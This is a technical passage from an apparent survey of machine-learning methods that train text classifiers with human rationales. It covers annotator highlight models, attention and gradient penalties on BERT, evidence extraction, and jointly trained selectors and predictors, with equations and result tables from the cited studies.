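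A word of weight zero adds nothing to either channel feature, so the language part alone determines whether it gets an I. Four basic features count the transitions between tags: O to O, O to I, I to I and I to O. An annotator with a high weight on O to I marks many phrases, and a high weight on I to I makes the marked phrases longer. Other features link the start and end of a highlight to punctuation and to the grammatical phrases that a parser finds. The fitted weight for ending a highlight just after a full stop was 3.55, which multiplies the odds of stopping there by about 35, other things being equal.

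In "tedious experience", the negative weight of "tedious" makes a highlight likely. The annotator's habit of finishing the phrase accounts for the highlight on "experience", so that word needs no weight of its own. Unmarked words also affect the weights. If "Carrey" had a strongly negative weight, the model would predict that annotators highlight the name in negative reviews. They don't, so training moves the weight towards zero. A contrast constraint can't do this directly. However, training can wrongly reduce a word's weight when an annotator skips a good piece of evidence. Zaidan and Eisner suggested adding a parameter for how lazy the annotator was on each review, but didn't try it.

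### Keeping the knowledge in the classifier

In Zaidan and Eisner's model, the channel part depends on each word only through its weight in $\theta$. They exclude features for individual words, such as one recording that annotators often mark "great". Such features would predict highlights better, but they could account for the highlights on "great" without changing the classifier's weight for that word. The information would go into $\phi$, which is not used to label new reviews.

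They allowed the language part exceptions for four punctuation marks and the words "no", "not", "so", "very" and "quite", which often begin a highlight. This is a small leak, because the model can attribute a highlight that begins with "not" to style when "not" also deserves some credit.

A related difficulty is that there are far more tags than labels. A set of 100 reviews has 100 labels but around 74,000 tags. In early experiments, training improved the fit to the highlights at the expense of the labels, and classification accuracy dropped noticeably. The remedy was to multiply the highlight term by a small constant $C$:

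$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + C \sum_i \log p_\phi(r_i \mid x_i, y_i, \theta) - \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2} - \frac{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}{2\sigma_\phi^2}$$

The best values of $C$ on development data were typically between 1/300 and 1/50, which gives the 74,000 tags the influence of roughly 250 to 1,500 tags at full weight.

Training first fits $\theta$ to the labels alone. It then holds $\theta$ fixed and fits $\phi$, estimating how this annotator highlights if the current weights are right. Next, it holds $\phi$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to fit both the labels and the highlights. These last two steps repeat until the values settle at a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall. The first estimate of the annotator's style depends on a rather poor classifier, but the style has only 115 parameters in the full model, and there are tens of thousands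 of tags to fit them to.

### Gains over the contrast method

Four annotators each highlighted the same 100 training reviews. The table shows accuracy on 200 test reviews for the new method and the 2007 contrast method, each beside the same type of classifier trained only on labels.

| Annotator | Log-linear, labels only | Log-linear with highlight model | Support vector machine, labels only | Support vector machine with contrast examples |
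|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 71.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| A3 | 73.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| A4 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| A5 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% |

The highlight model added between three and six points, or six to twelve test reviews, and Zaidan and Eisner report that the improvements were usually significant. It beat the contrast method by one to three points. With larger training sets, for which only A0 had supplied highlights, it scored higher than the contrast method at every size, but the difference was not significant at 200, 1,000 or 1,600 reviews.

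Most of the model's detail was unnecessary for classification. The two channel features and the four basic transitions gave almost all the benefit. The features for punctuation and grammar made the model better at predicting highlights but hardly any better at labelling reviews.

Accuracy aside, the new method doesn't need contrast examples. Making one by deleting a phrase from a list of word features is easy, because most words are absent from most reviews anyway, but it isn't clear what should replace the pixels that an annotator has circled in a picture. Zaidan and Eisner argue that their highlight term could be added to the training of any classifier. That seems optimistic, because someone has to design a channel part for each kind of classifier, and theirs relies on each word having a single weight. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference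 with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, remark that it is less clear how to use highlights in deep networks, where features are not neatly separated.

### Borrowing another annotator's style

If $\phi$ captures a personal style, one annotator's $\phi$ should be less useful for interpreting another's highlights. Zaidan and Eisner tested this by training on each annotator's highlights with each of the other annotators' $\phi$. Averaged over the four annotators, accuracy was 71.25% with labels alone, 73.25% with another annotator's $\phi$ and 75.75% with the annotator's own. Using another annotator's $\phi$ gave no improvement over labels alone in two of the twelve pairings, and it never reduced accuracy.

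Some of this difference may be noise. The style parameters of A3 and A5 predicted each other's highlights as well as their own to three decimal places, which suggests the two annotators highlighted in much the same way. Yet exchanging their parameters lowered accuracy for each annotator by three points, or six test reviews.

Later work shows that highlighting style also depends on the instructions. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had crowd workers highlight 100 short film-review excerpts under seven sets of instructions. When asked to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the label, workers marked 21% of the words, and 10% of the marked words were common ones such as "the" and "is". When shown examples with complete phrases marked, they marked 45% of the words, and 28% of those were common ones. The removal instruction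 also produced the best agreement between workers on the film reviews, but not on a set of common-sense questions.

The instructions given to annotators can change which extraction method seems best. Chiang and Lee compared people's highlights with the top-scoring words from several methods that rate each word's importance to a trained model. One of these methods, integrated gradients, had an agreement score of 0.47 under the wording about removal and 0.34 with the complete-phrase examples. A simpler gradient method came second under the removal wording, with 0.42, and tied for first with the complete-phrase examples, with 0.41.

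Highlights that annotators agree on aren't necessarily better for training. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, used social media posts that several people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They compared the words that at least one annotator had marked with the words that all of them had marked. The larger set had better sufficiency scores for all four models they tested, and training with it mostly gave better results. They infer that an individual annotator's tendency to mark generously probably affects the quality of the data. The sufficiency result is weak evidence because the two sets differ in length. The training results are more relevant, but they come from one dataset.

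Some differences in highlighting follow social groups. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected highlights from 744 people in six groups defined by age and ethnicity. They compared only texts that all six groups had labelled the same way, and still found systematic differences in which words people marked. On the sentiment tasks, younger Black annotators agreed least with the others. Rationales extracted from 16 neural models generally matched those of older and white annotators best. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054 on a measure of word overlap where the average score was 0.29. Only one person from each group highlighted any given text, so the study had to average over many texts to separate group habits from personal ones.

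Researchers often combine several people's highlights by majority vote, which removes the variation between annotators. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each word a score based on how many annotators marked it. In one post attacking supporters of immigration, two annotators chose "hate speech" and one chose "offensive", and only the one who chose "offensive" marked the word "idiot". A majority vote would drop that word along with the reason for the minority's label. Muscato and colleagues conclude that graded highlights generally help, but their results are mixed. They used a measure of how well models ranked marked words above unmarked ones. For one type of model, training on graded labels and highlights raised this measure from 0.753 to 0.798 on English posts. On Portuguese comments, the best graded version scored 0.814, compared with 0.831 for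 majority votes.

Two annotators may highlight the same passage for different reasons, as *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) notes in its study of how people mark rationales in human-rights cases. The paper suggests collecting free-text explanations as well. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses data of this kind, in which four annotators wrote a sentence to justify each label they gave to about 500 pairs of sentences. It aims to generate explanations that follow a particular annotator's reasoning. This resembles fitting a separate $\phi$ for each person, but the explanations, unlike highlights, are not parts of the text.

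### Predicting the highlights themselves

Zaidan and Eisner predicted highlights only to get a better classifier. In *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) instead used labels to get better highlights. They wanted to give users evidence, which they define as information that lets users quickly check whether a prediction is correct.

A model can't learn what counts as evidence from labels alone. In a large set of IMDb film reviews, the word "horror" predicts a negative review because horror films tend to get lower ratings than other genres. No expert would mark the word as evidence that a review is negative. In "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", the evidence is the complaint about cohesion. Pruthi and colleagues credit the observation about horror films to Kaushik and colleagues, who treat genre as a spurious cue. Kaushik and colleagues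 hired people to rewrite reviews, making only the changes needed to reverse the label. When they trained classifiers on the original and rewritten reviews together, genre stopped predicting the label.

Pruthi and colleagues relied on a small number of human highlights instead. They had labels for 25,000 training reviews and highlights for 1,200, taken from the 2007 collection. With $e$ for the evidence, they split the probability of labels and evidence as

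$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(e \mid x, y)$$

The model classifies the review first and then extracts evidence for the label, so every labelled review can train the classifier even though few have highlights. A model that extracts first and classifies from the extract needs highlights to train both steps if each is directly supervised.

The classifier was BERT, a neural network pre-trained on a large amount of text. A conditional random field tagged each word as evidence or not, using BERT's internal representation of the word. The tagger could also have separate weights for each label, so that "brilliant" is more likely to be tagged as evidence in a positive review than in a negative one. The ban on word-specific features is unnecessary here because the goal is now to predict the highlights.

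They tested the method on film reviews and on sentences from news articles that people had marked for propaganda. The scores are F1 for the extracted words, out of 100.

| Method | Film reviews | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention scores in BERT, no highlights used | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Attention trained to match highlights | 43.1 | 34.2 |
| Tagger trained on highlights only | 42.6 | 39.1 |
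| Tagger and classifier sharing one BERT | 45.4 | 41.5 |
| The same, with the predicted label | 46.3 | 41.2 |
| The same, with the true label | 46.8 | 45.0 |

Attention scores measure how much BERT draws on each word. Human highlights made by far the largest difference on film reviews, and sharing BERT with the classifier added another 2.8 points. Providing the label helped if it was right, but the propaganda classifier made too many mistakes for its predictions to be useful. With fewer than 100 highlighted film reviews, training the attention scores worked best because it introduces no new parameters. With more than 100, the shared model did better.

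One person highlighted all the film reviews, and other annotators would have marked different amounts, so some of the errors behind the score of 46 are probably differences in highlighting style. The tagger can also extract evidence for either label. Given a review that called a thriller's plot "cumbersome" but praised another film's clever script, it picked out the complaint for the negative label and the praise for the positive one. This helps a reader check an uncertain prediction. But because the tagger learns from human highlights, its extracts can be plausible without being faithful to the classifier.

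## Human rationales in the training of neural classifiers

The contrast constraints of 2007 and the highlight model of 2008 both act on the weights of individual words. A neural network has no such weights, because it turns each word into a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and then mixes the vectors of different words. Training a network on highlights therefore requires another quantity for the highlights to act on. Three candidates are how much each sentence contributes to the prediction, how much attention the network gives each word, and how much the prediction changes when a word changes slightly.

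### Weighting sentences

In *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) introduced what they described as the first neural text classifier to use human rationales. A convolutional network slides filters along a sentence, each covering a few neighbouring words, and keeps each filter's strongest response. These responses form a vector $x_{ij}$ for sentence $j$ of document $i$. Zhang and colleagues predicted the document's label from a sum of its sentence vectors with unequal weights, whereas the simplest method would weight them all equally.

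Training has two stages. The network first learns to sort sentences into positive rationales, negative rationales and neutral sentences. On film reviews, a sentence counts as a rationale if it contains a highlighted phrase. With $s_{ij}$ for the correct class of a sentence, the first loss is

$$L_{\text{sentence}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p(s_{ij} \mid x_{ij})$$

The second stage uses the resulting probabilities as weights and trains the network on the document labels:

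$$d_i = \sum_j \max(p^{ij}_{\text{pos}},\, p^{ij}_{\text{neg}})\; x_{ij}, \qquad L_{\text{document}} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid d_i)$$

A plot summary with rationale probabilities of 0.03 and 0.05 gets a weight of 0.05 in the sum, while a sentence such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking" might get 0.9.

Weighting sentences this way makes the network draw mostly on those that resemble highlighted ones, but it doesn't identify which words in them matter. If an annotator highlights "Carrey is tedious throughout", the whole sentence gets a high weight, and the network can still learn to rely on "Carrey". Sentences with low weights also still contribute. In a 300-sentence article, sentences at a twentieth of their full weight together count as much as 15 sentences at full weight.

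The sentences with the highest rationale probabilities are not always those that most influenced the classification, although Zhang and colleagues say that they are by construction. A sentence's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by how strongly its vector points towards a label, and the second factor can be close to zero even for a sentence with a weight of 0.9.

They tested the method on Zaidan and colleagues' film review dataset and on four medical tasks. In each medical task, a classifier predicts from the report of a clinical trial whether the trial avoided a particular source of bias, such as patients knowing which treatment they were getting. The table compares three ways of weighting the sentences.

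| Task | Equal weights | Weights learned from labels alone | Weights learned from rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.1% | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| Random assignment to treatments | 72.6% | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Concealment of the assignment | 72.9% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Blinding of patients and staff | 74.2% | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| Blinding of those who measure outcomes | 63.6% | 63.3% | 69.7% |

Rationales added 2.2 to 6.3 points over weights that the network learned from the labels. The gain was largest on the smallest medical collection, which had 2,706 articles, compared with about 8,000 to 11,500 in the other medical collections. Five datasets are too few to establish a trend, but it makes sense that rationales help most when the network has 300 sentences to search and few labels to learn from. On the film reviews in the same experiment, the contrast method with a support vector machine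 reached 88.9%, higher than every network trained without rationales.

### Supervising attention

The middle column of the table comes from a network with an attention mechanism, a part that learns how much weight to give each sentence or word. At every layer, BERT and other transformers update each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of all the words, and attention is the set of weights in that average. The standard BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of weights called heads. It classifies a text using the vector of a special marker at the beginning, so an experimenter can penalize any difference between the marker's attention weights and the human highlights.

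Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, add this penalty to the ordinary loss for a text of $n$ words:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} (a_m - r_m)^2$$

Here $a_m$ is the share of attention that word $m$ receives, and $r_m$ is 1 if people highlighted the word and 0 if they didn't. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

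The attention shares add up to 1, so two highlighted words can't both reach their target. In a ten-word post with two highlighted words, the sum divided by $n$ is 0.17 if attention is spread evenly over the post, 0.10 if one highlighted word gets all of it, and 0.05, the minimum, if the two get half each. On "tedious experience", this penalty would push the network to give "experience" as much attention as "tedious", just as the contrast constraint splits the credit between them when no other review determines how to divide it.

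Eilertsen and colleagues apply the penalty to only one of BERT's 144 attention heads. That head is in a layer well over halfway through the network, where each word's vector already contains information about other words in the text. Attention to "tedious" can therefore carry information about "Carrey". A word that gets a lot of attention may also have little effect on the prediction, depending on what the later layers do with its vector.

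### Penalizing gradients

The third method acts on the output of the network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input feature changes slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask an expert to mark features that should be irrelevant, and then penalize the network for being sensitive to them. Apart from a small penalty on the network's parameters, their loss is

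$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_{i,m}\Big(A_{im}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{im}} \sum_k \log p(k \mid x_i)\Big)^2$$

$A_{im}$ is 1 if feature $m$ is irrelevant in example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the inner sum runs over the possible labels. To use highlights, an experimenter would set $A_{im}$ to 1 for each word that people left unmarked.

Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on relevant features because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because they should be small when the network's prediction is already confident.

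The same problem affects the penalty if it uses the gradient of the probability. Take a linear classifier with a weight of 2 on "Carrey" in favour of a negative label, and a review that it classifies as negative with probability $p = 0.99$. The gradient of the probability is $2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.02$, or 0.0004 when squared, so the penalty for relying on the actor's name is almost zero. The gradient of the summed log probabilities is $2(1 - 2p) = -1.96$, or 3.84 when squared. This gradient, and therefore the penalty, is zero at $p = 0.5$, but Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice.

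The penalty makes the prediction insensitive to small changes in the unmarked words of the training texts. It doesn't force the network to use the marked words; only the ordinary loss encourages that. It also doesn't guarantee that deleting an unmarked word would leave the prediction unchanged, because deletion is a large change and a gradient describes only the effect of small ones.

Highlights are a risky source for $A$. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators left some good evidence unmarked, and the penalty would discourage the network from using it. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deleting the features partly because annotations can be imprecise. They also note that a mask is hard to specify over features that have no individual meaning, such as the separate numbers in a word's vector. They tested the penalty with expert masks on images and tabular data, not text.

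In one of those experiments, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits from pictures with a spurious cue, a grey square in a corner whose shade gave away the digit. In the test pictures, the shade was random. Without the penalty, accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level that the same network reached on ordinary digits.

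In another test, two different rules sorted small coloured pictures equally well, and the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the other rule instead. Marking them on 50 pictures, 0.2% of the training data, was enough if every batch of training examples included some of those pictures.

Hints also sometimes reduced the amount of data needed. When the mask ruled out everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures instead of almost 10,000. But the network did worse with a mask that ruled out the corners than with no mask until it had enough examples, presumably because the remaining rule was harder to learn. Human highlights could likewise lower accuracy when there are few examples, if people mark evidence that is harder for the network to use than other valid evidence.

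Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult in practice. Developers normally try several settings and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but if that data contains the same spurious cue, this method will select a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the two parts of the loss about equal in size.

### How people judged the explanations

A network trained on human rationales can also produce its own. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested whether people prefer such a network's rationales to those of a network trained without human rationales. They repeated the film-review experiment of Zhang and colleagues and took the three sentences with the highest weights from each network. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review with different sentences highlighted and chose the copy whose highlights better supported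 the label. At least two workers had to agree on an answer.

The workers preferred the network trained on rationales for 43% of the reviews and the one with ordinary attention for 20%, and judged the two equal for 36%. For one positive review, the network with ordinary attention ranked a sentence about the limits of New York society first, while the network trained on rationales ranked praise for the performances first. Workers still preferred the sentences ranked by ordinary attention to randomly chosen ones, by 57% to 16%.

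This is evidence about plausibility only, since the workers couldn't tell which sentences the network had used. A network trained to pick the sentences that people pick should do well when other people judge the result.

The comparison also covered only the 166 test reviews that both networks classified correctly. Strout and colleagues looked informally at reviews that both got wrong and found that the network trained on rationales tended to select sentences that supported its wrong answer, while ordinary attention more often selected sentences that supported the right one. They didn't have enough cases to be sure of this. If the pattern holds, rationale training makes mistakes look better supported and so harder for a reader to catch.

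### What pretraining leaves to learn

The networks of Zhang and colleagues started with pretrained word vectors and had to learn nearly everything else from a few thousand documents. BERT learns a great deal about language before it is trained on labelled reviews, so it may not need human rationales to identify "tedious" as a sign of a negative review.

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) sort the uses of human explanations into three kinds. An explanation can be an extra target for the model to predict, an extra input for it to read, or a prior, meaning information about which parameter values to prefer. Contrast constraints and gradient penalties are priors. They argue that all three uses can help only if an explanation contains something that the model doesn't already know and can't work out from the text.

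Hase and Bansal thought explanations were most promising as model inputs. For each new text, their system searches the explanations that people gave for earlier examples and passes the relevant ones to RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT. On an artificial task designed to require explanations, accuracy was above 95% with them and below 65% without them. Retrieving explanations brought no improvement on three real datasets. They infer from the artificial task that the real datasets fail to meet at least one of six conditions for success. The result is only indirect evidence about highlights, because giving a model explanations of other texts is quite different from training it to find the relevant parts of a text.

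Carton and colleagues tested highlights more directly by giving BERT only the highlighted parts of a passage. On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, BERT classifies proposed answers as correct or incorrect. Ordinary BERT was right 68% of the time with the whole passage and 74% with only the question, the answer and the human-highlighted sentences. In one story, Susan has five friends and calls them all, and the question is how many people she called. A model that selected its own words from the passage left out the sentence containing "five" and got the answer wrong, but it answered correctly when given the human highlights.

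Showing BERT only the highlights raised its accuracy by six points overall, but it also made some correct answers wrong. BERT missed 26% of the questions when it saw only the highlights, and it would have answered 27% of those correctly from the full passage. The highlights therefore cost it about 7% of all answers, so they must have corrected about 13%. For the answers it lost, BERT evidently depended on something outside the highlighted sentences.

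When Carton and colleagues deleted about 40% of the highlighted words at random, the advantage of the highlights disappeared, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On two other datasets, FEVER and e-SNLI, BERT needed more than 90% of the highlighted words to gain anything. The task in FEVER is to decide whether a Wikipedia extract supports a claim, and the task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

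New texts don't come with human highlights, so a model has to predict the highlights before it can use them. Carton and colleagues trained one BERT to predict the highlights and another to classify the text from the result. They tried several changes suggested by their analysis, such as penalizing missed words more than extra ones and ignoring human highlights that mislead the classifier. The improvement over ordinary BERT was 3% on MultiRC and 0.4% on e-SNLI.

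The e-SNLI highlights had seemed far more promising, because BERT classified texts reduced to their highlights with nearly 100% accuracy after additional training on such texts. Carton and colleagues attributed this to leakage. The annotators had received different highlighting instructions for each label, so which words they highlighted revealed the label. A classifier can't use that clue on a text that nobody has highlighted.

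### Fourteen tasks and four models

In the broadest recent test, Kamp and colleagues trained four pretrained models with an attention penalty on the last layer. BERT and its successor ModernBERT update each word's vector using the words on both sides of it, while Pythia and GPT-Neo use only the words that come before. All four have between 110 and 160 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. Kamp and colleagues derived 14 versions of a task from six datasets and ran each combination three times.

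The table shows F1 scores for some of the tasks without the penalty. The figure in brackets is the relative change after training with the penalty.

| Task | BERT | ModernBERT | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an argument? Familiar topics | 0.808 (+1%) | 0.733 (+1%) | 0.741 (−7%) | 0.677 (−1%) |
| Is it an argument? New topics | 0.692 (+14%) | 0.702 (−3%) | 0.712 (−7%) | 0.674 (−3%) |
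| Hate speech | 0.660 (+1%) | 0.499 (+22%) | 0.582 (+7%) | 0.542 (+2%) |
| Sentiment of film-review excerpts | 0.898 (0%) | 0.748 (+3%) | 0.864 (0%) | 0.676 (0%) |
| e-SNLI | 0.894 (0%) | 0.807 (−2%) | 0.860 (0%) | 0.706 (−1%) |
| Does it name a person? | 0.967 (+1%) | 0.722 (+1%) | 0.924 (+1%) | 0.755 (0%) |

The hate-speech row uses every word that at least one annotator marked. Of the 56 combinations of model and task, 27 improved on average. Ten of those improvements held up when Kamp and colleagues resampled the three runs to estimate uncertainty, and five of the ten were BERT's.

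The most interesting result is for classifying whether a sentence argues for or against something, such as the minimum wage. A classifier can do well on the topics in its training data by learning their vocabulary, but this fails on new topics. Without the penalty, BERT scored 0.808 on familiar topics and 0.692 on new ones. With it, the score on new topics rose to about 0.79. As intended, the highlights apparently steered the model away from topic vocabulary, a spurious cue.

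But the penalty didn't help any of the other three models on new topics, perhaps partly because they had less to gain. Without it, GPT-Neo lost almost nothing on new topics, and Pythia and ModernBERT lost about 0.03, compared with 0.116 for BERT. That wouldn't explain why Pythia lost 7% on both versions.

ModernBERT's 22% gain on hate speech is the largest in the study, but the model started from a very low score and reached about 0.61, still below BERT without highlights. Kamp and colleagues used mostly default training settings and acknowledge that more tuning would have given better models. Part of the gain may therefore make up for a poorly tuned baseline.

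In the easy task of deciding whether a sentence names a person, by contrast, the highlight is the name itself, so it contains everything a classifier needs. BERT already scored 0.967 without the highlights, which left little room for improvement. The same probably applies to BERT on film-review excerpts.

Other results on new domains are also mixed. Kamp and colleagues cite Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2022), who found improvements in and out of domain on natural language inference, and Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025), who found that guiding a model with rationales didn't necessarily help out of domain.

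### Can sufficiency predict the gain?

It would be useful to know before paying annotators whether their highlights will help. Sufficiency looks like a natural test because highlights that score well must contain most of the evidence, and training on them should therefore improve the classifier. Kamp and colleagues measured sufficiency as the fall in the probability of the correct label and compared it with the benefit from the attention penalty.

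Sufficiency was not reliably linked to the gains from training on highlights. Across the six datasets, better sufficiency went with larger gains for BERT, but the correlation (−0.49, p = 0.33) could easily be chance. For the other models it was weak or absent. The example of people's names suggests why. Even perfectly sufficient highlights may give the model no new information, and what matters for training is how they differ from what the model would have used anyway.

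For individual texts, the pattern even seemed to reverse. The texts that the models mostly classified correctly had highlights with the worst sufficiency scores, except for ModernBERT, where there was little difference. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mainly reflects how the rest of the text affects the prediction, and rename it "contextual impact".

Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. On a task with two labels, the score can exceed 0.5 only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which means the classification is correct. A score below −0.5 likewise guarantees a wrong classification. The extreme scores that Kamp and colleagues found most revealing are therefore partly built into the measure, and they are weak evidence about the quality of the highlights.

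BERT and Pythia were also tested again after training with the penalty. If the models had learned to rely on the highlighted words, those words alone should have become closer to sufficient. Instead, their sufficiency scores moved further from zero or became more variable. So even where attention training raised accuracy, this test gave no sign that the models had come to depend on the highlighted words as intended.

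### Attention that matches, predictions that barely move

Eilertsen and colleagues were more interested in explanations than in accuracy. They trained BERT on HateXplain, the collection of about 20,000 English posts that Kamp and colleagues also used, and a Portuguese BERT on 7,000 Portuguese posts. They applied the penalty only to offensive or hateful posts with human highlights. At test time, they took the words with the most attention as the rationale.

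The table shows the English results for different strengths of the penalty. Overlap is an F1 score for matches between extracted and human rationales. The accuracy figures are somewhat noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.007 over five runs at $\alpha = 10$.

| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Overlap with human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.684 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.679 | 0.397 |
| 1 | 0.689 | 0.503 |
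| 10 | 0.695 | 0.537 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.572 |

Overlap rose about thirtyfold, while accuracy rose by at most a point or two. The Portuguese results look similar, with overlap rising from 0 to 0.716 at $\alpha = 10$ and the classification score (F1 averaged over the labels) from 0.903 to 0.910. The choice of layer and head made little difference, at least in the second half of the network. We would expect these results if the supervised head had learned to mark the words that people mark while the rest of BERT classified the posts much as before. The experiment shows that attention can come to resemble human reasoning without much change in the predictions, but it doesn't prove that this explanation is correct.

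The paper's abstract describes the explanations as "more faithful and human-aligned". The claim about human alignment is well supported, but the evidence for greater faithfulness is mixed. On the English posts, sufficiency improved from 0.057 for ordinary BERT's attention to −0.013, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417. Deleting the highlighted words therefore reduced the model's confidence slightly less than it did for ordinary BERT.

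The gap is much wider in Portuguese. Eilertsen and colleagues compared their method with LIME and SHAP, which estimate each word's importance by observing how a trained model responds to altered texts. On the same Portuguese model without the penalty, LIME scored 0.909 on comprehensiveness and SHAP scored 0.846, while the supervised attention scored 0.454. The supervised attention did better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with −0.036 against 0.024 for LIME and 0.022 for SHAP. Deleting the words that the supervised head selected left the model with about half its confidence, so it must have been using other words as well.

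In one of their examples, matching attention more closely to the human rationales improved the prediction but did not correct it. The post compares taking in refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop, and the annotators labelled it hate speech. Ordinary BERT gave that label a probability of 7%, with its attention scattered over the post. After training with the penalty, attention moved to the words of the comparison that people had marked, and the probability rose to 39%. Both models still classified the post as offensive rather than as hate speech.

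Eilertsen and colleagues also report that accuracy rises from 0.696 to 0.814 when they remove 335 test posts with doubtful labels, about a sixth of the test set. They found these posts by analysing the model's predictions, and they accept that some may be genuine disagreements. Removing posts where a model disagrees with the annotators will raise its accuracy whether or not the annotators were wrong.

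The new method scored lower on fairness than an ordinary BERT from earlier work, probably because of some part of the set-up other than training on highlights. It scored 0.714, against BERT's 0.762, at telling toxic posts from normal ones when both mention an identity group. In Eilertsen and colleagues' own experiments, the score stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 at every strength of the penalty, including zero.

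### Rationales written by language models

Human highlights are expensive, which Eilertsen and colleagues say limits the extension of their method to new languages. A language model can produce rationales much more cheaply, and they describe two earlier hate-speech systems that use one for this purpose. One of these, SHIELD (Nirmal and colleagues, 2024), prompts GPT-3.5 to extract the words that support a judgement. Its classifier then takes as input a vector for the post and a vector for the extracted words.

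HARE (Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains on step-by-step reasoning written by a language model. In its best version, the language model also saw human-written annotations, and accuracy reached 85.4%, compared with 84.2% for training on the human annotations alone. The gain is small and the human annotations were still needed, so this result is weaker than the 2010 claim that automatic rationales were just as helpful as human ones for film reviews. HARE also uses free text, which can supply background knowledge that a highlight cannot contain.

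A classifier that takes extracts as input, like SHIELD's, needs one for every new post it labels, so the language model has to stay in use after training. A network trained with an attention or gradient penalty needs only the plain text.

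## Training a selector and a predictor together

The methods described so far need a person or another model to mark rationales on at least some of the training texts. In 2016, Lei and colleagues removed this requirement by training the selector and the predictor at the same time, using only texts and their labels. Both are neural networks, and the predictor receives only the words that the selector keeps. The selector learns from the predictor's errors, on the assumption that an extract which leads to the right label probably contains good evidence for it.

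### The cost of a mask

Lei and colleagues used reviews from BeerAdvocate, where people rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste from 0 to 5 stars and describe them all in one text of about 145 words. The task is to predict the rating for one of these aspects, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Write $x$ for a review of $n$ words and $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ for the mask, with $z_t = 1$ if the mask keeps word $t$. The selector gives each word a probability, and the training program draws the mask at random from these probabilities. In the simpler version of the selector, the draws are independent:

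$$p_\theta(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(z_t \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters. Each probability still depends on the context, because the selector reads the review in both directions before computing it. In the second version, which Lei and colleagues call recurrent, each choice also depends on the choices for earlier words. The selector can then continue a phrase it has started or avoid picking the same word twice.

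The predictor, with parameters $\phi$, computes a rating $f_\phi(z, x)$ from the kept words. The cost of a mask has three parts:

$$c(z) = \big(f_\phi(z, x) - y\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second adds $\lambda_1$ for every kept word, and the third adds $\lambda_2$ for every place where the mask switches between keeping and dropping words.

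Lei and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, keeping the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" in the middle of a review adds a penalty of 6 × 0.0003 for length and 2 × 0.0006 for breaks, or 0.0030 in total. Keeping six isolated words creates twelve breaks and adds 0.0090, and keeping all 145 words adds 0.0435. The best predictor had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on full reviews, which corresponds to an error of a little under half a star. The penalties are therefore large enough to rule out keeping everything, and they are much smaller for a phrase than for the same number of isolated words.

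Both networks are trained to minimize the expected cost over the masks that the selector might draw:

$$\min_{\theta, \phi} \sum_{(x, y)} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[c(z)\big]$$

### Information about the label

Most later systems predict a class instead of a rating. They replace the squared error with the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. The objective then has an interpretation in information theory.

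Let $Y$ be the label and $R$ the kept words. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the label is before anyone reads the text, and $H(Y \mid R)$ measures the uncertainty that remains after reading only the rationale. The difference is the mutual information between rationale and label:

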